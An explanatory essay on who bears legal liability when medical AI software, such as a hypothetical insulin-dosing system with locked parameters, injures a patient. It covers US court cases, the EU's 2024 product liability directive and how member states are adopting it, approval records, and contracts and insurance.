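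Court decisions on injuries from medical AI are still rare. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, both inside and outside healthcare. The medical cases involved faulty software for managing care or resources, clinicians' reliance on software when making decisions, or malfunctioning software inside devices.

One case in the last group, *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, closely resembles an error in an insulin parameter. Somebody made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The lawsuit named physicians, a technician and the clinic.

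*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) involved software that screened people for heart disease. It classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result, or reached the right one themselves, go to trial. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement gave physicians the final decision. The developer also wasn't a "healthcare provider" under state law.

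A similar clause would fit the insulin unit badly. A doctor who reads a screening result can disagree before anyone acts on it, but the insulin AI sets the pump through the limit check, and no doctor sees most of the doses. A hospital should look for such a clause before it signs the contract, because the vendor may later cite it to argue that the doctor was in charge.

Across the 51 decisions, patients struggled when they could show that software had made an error but not how or why. With AI, the explanation may lie in millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Mello and Guha also found that courts appear not to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a simple program could affect a case about a neural network. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers and notes that a single decision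 may involve a developer, a data provider, a hospital and a clinician.

These published decisions leave out the many disputes that end in a private settlement, so they are a better guide to the arguments courts take seriously than to how often patients get paid.

### Lowe v. Cerner

The closest case to a dispute over a protocol parameter is the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), which is about a default start time. The court sets out the facts in the light most favourable to the patient's side, as appeal courts do when there has been no trial.

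In April 2016 Michael Taylor, aged 25, had his gall bladder removed at Virginia Hospital Center. Taylor had sleep apnoea, so the surgeon, Alexandria Booth, ordered continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software made by Cerner, choosing "daily" for the frequency and "once" for the recurrence. The "once" setting triggered a default start time of 10 a.m., which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy's medication orders, so the monitoring would begin the next morning.

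The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. as the start time. Cerner had hard-coded this display, so the hospital couldn't change it. The correct time appeared on a later list of unsigned orders, but the oxygen order was the last of 30 and its details were several screens down. The software let Booth sign all 30 together without viewing them. Around 10:30 the next morning, Booth found Taylor unresponsive. Taylor had suffered brain damage and can no longer walk or bathe independently. Neither side disputed that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury.

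The hospital and Booth's employer settled a malpractice claim. Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, separately sued Cerner for $50 million, alleging negligent design and failure to warn. The trial court ruled for Cerner in 2020 without a trial, attributing most of the alleged defects to the hospital's choices. In a commentary on that ruling, Yeary (2020) described the software as a "framework" that the hospital had configured and used for six years before the injury.

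On appeal, the Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one and sent both claims back for trial. The hospital had chosen 10 a.m., but Cerner had designed the misleading display and the group signature. A jury could find that both were defects that contributed to the injury. Under Virginia law an injury can have several legal causes, and Lowe didn't have to rule out mistakes by the surgeon, the nurses or the hospital. To escape liability by blaming them, Cerner had to show that its own conduct hadn't contributed "in the slightest degree".

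Cerner's software had federal certification for "safety-enhanced design", but this wasn't conclusive, because Lowe could rely on industry usability standards and on what users reasonably expect. The failure-to-warn claim drew on a 2009 complaint from a physician at another hospital that the software had delayed a patient's medicine until the next day. Cerner had responded there by making the start time a brighter colour.

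Judge Wilkinson dissented, calling it a "many hands" case in which the manufacturer's part was remote. The hospital had used the software for six years without such an accident, the correct time was on the summary screen, and staff had also missed a separate monitoring order from the anaesthetist. He thought Lowe had sued Cerner for its money, after settling with the hospital within Virginia's malpractice limits, and warned that such suits could discourage useful products.

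The decision established only that a jury should decide whether Cerner was liable. It is also unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts in the circuit. However, its reasoning fits the insulin example. Suppose the committee lowers the maximum to 8, but the vendor's screen still shows 12 and a doctor relies on it. The hospital chose the maximum and the vendor designed the display, so both could be liable.

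If the vendor's approval screen lets the chief pharmacist sign 30 parameter changes as a group with one click, and the dangerous change is at the bottom of the list, the pharmacist could argue that the screen was defective. That argument would be weaker if the hospital had asked for the one-click button.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, which a correction changed in May 2026). The older rules still apply to earlier products, so the insulin software's release date determines which rules cover it. If the vendor has updated the software since its release, the parties may argue about which version counts.

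The directive's definition of a product includes software, which settles the dispute over whether software counts as one. Manufacturers are liable without fault, so the patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Two factors in that test matter especially for locked parameters. Courts must consider how a product's ability to continue learning affects it. If the AI learned to raise its own maximum, the vendor couldn't rely only on the argument that the software was safe when sold. Courts must also consider whether a product whose "very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. A limit check sold as a safety device would seem to be such a product, so a failure that let 12 units an hour through would be strong evidence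 of a defect.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which most vendors of dosing software will have. The vendor may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can exclude this defence. According to Covington's survey (2025, updated August 2026), Finland's draft excludes it, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep it.

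### When a hospital becomes a manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product safety rules treat it as substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and create or increase a hazard.

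Raising the maximum from 8 to 12 within the permitted range of 4 to 12 probably isn't a substantial modification, because the vendor foresaw that choice. The hospital's liability for approving 12 would then depend on national negligence or contract law, which the directive leaves in place. If the hospital's engineers removed the range check and allowed 80, or replaced the dosing model, the hospital could become liable as a manufacturer, without the patient having to prove that anyone was careless.

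A hospital that builds its own insulin calculator may also count as a manufacturer, since the definition covers people who develop a product for their own use. But the product must have entered service "in the course of a commercial activity", and a public hospital might argue that treating patients isn't one.

A bad approval by the hospital doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient if the product was also defective. For example, if a national court finds that the vendor's permitted range was unsafe and that the committee was careless to choose 12, the patient can recover the full amount from the vendor. The vendor can then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. The vendor can't use a contract to limit its liability to the patient.

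### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can order the defendant to present complicated material in an understandable form. If the vendor refuses to disclose its test results, the court presumes that the product was defective. A defendant can also request evidence from the patient.

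The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm. If the signed file contains the value 8 but the limit check sends 12 to the pump, that looks like an obvious malfunction, and the patient wouldn't need to explain the faulty code.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. Severe low glucose, for example, is a typical result of too much insulin. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are at least likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

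These rules would help most when the AI changed the value or when nobody can explain a dose. They would help less when the committee made the mistake, because the directive's disclosure duty applies to the defendant in a product claim. If the patient sues only the vendor and the hospital holds the log, how the patient gets it depends on national procedure. Patients generally have three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years, which is a good reason to keep old parameter files and logs for at least that long.

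### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

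Germany has since finished too, so at least four of the 27 states are ready. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to the Austrian blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, and the full parliament planned to vote on 25 November (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

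The delay matters to patients because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not allow them to create a new presumption.

National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for patients to benefit from the presumptions. According to Covington, Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's draft limits orders to how the defendant presents existing evidence. An insulin vendor selling in both countries could face different demands for evidence after the same injury.

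The directive doesn't cover ordinary negligence by a hospital or doctor. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps and the renewed calls for legislation with a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers remain divided over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

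### Does locking make liability clearer?

Mello and Guha found that patients in American cases often lose when they can't explain how software went wrong. Locking helps because a maximum of 12 in a signed file is easy to explain. The file shows who approved the limit, and the change record shows what evidence they had. If the limit had existed only as a tendency in the model's weights, the patient might have needed several experts just to establish that it had changed.

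The same record can protect a careful approver, because courts judge negligence by whether a decision was reasonable at the time, not by how it turned out. A chief pharmacist who can produce the evidence, the test results and an independent review is in a much better position than one who remembers a discussion but has no notes.

However, the patient's lawyer can also use the record to identify who approved the parameter. Suppose one committee member objected that 12 units an hour would endanger patients with failing kidneys, and was outvoted. The minutes would be strong evidence that the hospital knew of the danger. Peer-review laws in many American states keep some committee discussions confidential, but the signed parameter file and the pump log are ordinary operating records, so the court would probably see them.

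An approver can be blamed for refusing a change as well as for approving one. If the committee rejects a request to raise the stop threshold from 70 to 80, and a patient whose last reading was 75 then has a severe low, the rejected request is evidence that somebody had warned of the problem.

After an injury, a hospital might delay correcting a parameter for fear that the correction will be used as evidence against it. The law reduces that risk somewhat. US federal courts, and most state courts, generally don't let a patient use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence. Under the EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better version came out afterwards.

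The more serious objection is that a signature can move blame to somebody with little control. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a clinic that buys an AI system more accurate than its doctors and asks them only to check its output. Because checking is quick, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. The doctors soon have no time to think, so they accept almost everything. When a patient comes to harm, the doctor who clicked "accept" is the obvious person to blame, although the clinic set the workload and the manufacturer designed the system. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the phrase "liability sponge" for a person in this position.

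The example is hypothetical and concerns doctors treating individual patients. The argument applies at least as well to a pharmacist who signs parameters, since one signature affects every patient on the unit. Signing can also shift blame from the vendor to the hospital. In a locked system, the hospital must sign the first parameter file before anyone can use the software. The vendor's lawyers can then call the vendor's default of 12 the hospital's own approved value, although the pharmacist signed it on the first day because the vendor recommended it.

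*Lowe* suggests that an American court wouldn't have to accept this, since several parties can each be a legal cause of one injury. The EU directive goes further and doesn't let the hospital's mistake reduce the vendor's liability to the patient for a defective product. Either way, the patient has to choose whom to pursue, and the person named on the file is the easiest to find. The change record won't show that the manager scheduled 40 requests for a one-hour meeting unless the hospital decides to record that too.

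So a lock makes it clearer who approved a number, which is only part of who was responsible for it. A fairer record would include:

- the vendor's recommended value, and the evidence the vendor supplied for it;
- who chose the permitted range, and why;
- how much time the approvers had and how many other requests they reviewed that day;
- any information that the approvers asked for and didn't receive.

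### Contracts, insurance and shared duties

A contract can assign the cost of each kind of mistake before one happens. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output, and hospitals for errors from poor deployment or misuse. They argue that hospitals can bargain for such terms because many AI developers are competing for their business. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, might divide the insulin cases as follows:

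| Cause | Who might bear the cost under the contract |
|---|---|
| The vendor's default was 12 | The vendor, unless the hospital ignored a clear warning |
| The committee approved 12 | The hospital, unless the vendor withheld relevant evidence |
| A doctor overrode the limit | The hospital or the doctor's insurer |
| The AI changed the limit | The vendor, unless the hospital had switched off the lock |

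The contract needs a separate clause for the default value. Without one, the vendor could argue that the default of 12 became a deployment decision when the hospital first signed it. The clause could state that signing an unchanged default doesn't transfer responsibility for it to the hospital.

These terms bind the hospital and the vendor but not the patient, who can still sue either. They also protect the hospital only as far as the vendor can pay. Suppose a court in a state with no cap on malpractice awards orders $20 million in compensation and holds the hospital and the vendor each liable for the full amount. If the vendor has promised to cover the hospital but has only $5 million of insurance and no other assets, the hospital must pay the remaining $15 million. Mello and Guha therefore recommend that contracts specify minimum insurance. They also recommend specifying the hospital's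 duties to monitor the system after it goes live.

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that builds a small or very small company's software into its product can agree not to reclaim compensation from that company. A pump manufacturer that accepts this term for a start-up's dosing model takes on the start-up's risk. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule, and that Germany's drafters considered existing contract law sufficient.

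An injury from the insulin software could involve the vendor's product liability insurance, its technology errors insurance and the hospital's malpractice insurance, and each insurer may argue that another should pay. Reed Smith advises companies to check exclusions, the countries covered and any indemnities they have promised in contracts. The hospital should also confirm that its policy covers everyone who signs parameter files, including a contractor or an on-call pharmacist using the emergency key. A clinician's malpractice policy may cover treating patients but not approving software settings.

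Mello and Guha propose judging an AI tool's liability risk by how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them in time, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A lock should prevent some errors, but the signed record makes the remaining ones easier to prove. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital would have ten serious injuries without a lock and pay compensation for 20% of them, or two. If a lock cut injuries to three but raised the share compensated to 50%, the hospital would pay for 1.5 on average. If it cut injuries only to six, with the same 50% share, the hospital would pay for three. A hospital's lawyers might therefore hesitate over a lock that its patients would want.

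Sharing duties is the most direct way to address the liability sponge. Giorgetti and colleagues recommend training and enough time to examine the AI's output. For the insulin unit, this would mean that the chief pharmacist could refuse to sign without being penalised and could demand the vendor's test data, and that a second reviewer would decide independently. The hospital could also state in its policies that approval is an institutional decision and that it will defend any approver who followed the change path. A patient could still name the pharmacist in a lawsuit, but the pharmacist wouldn't have to pay for a lawyer alone.
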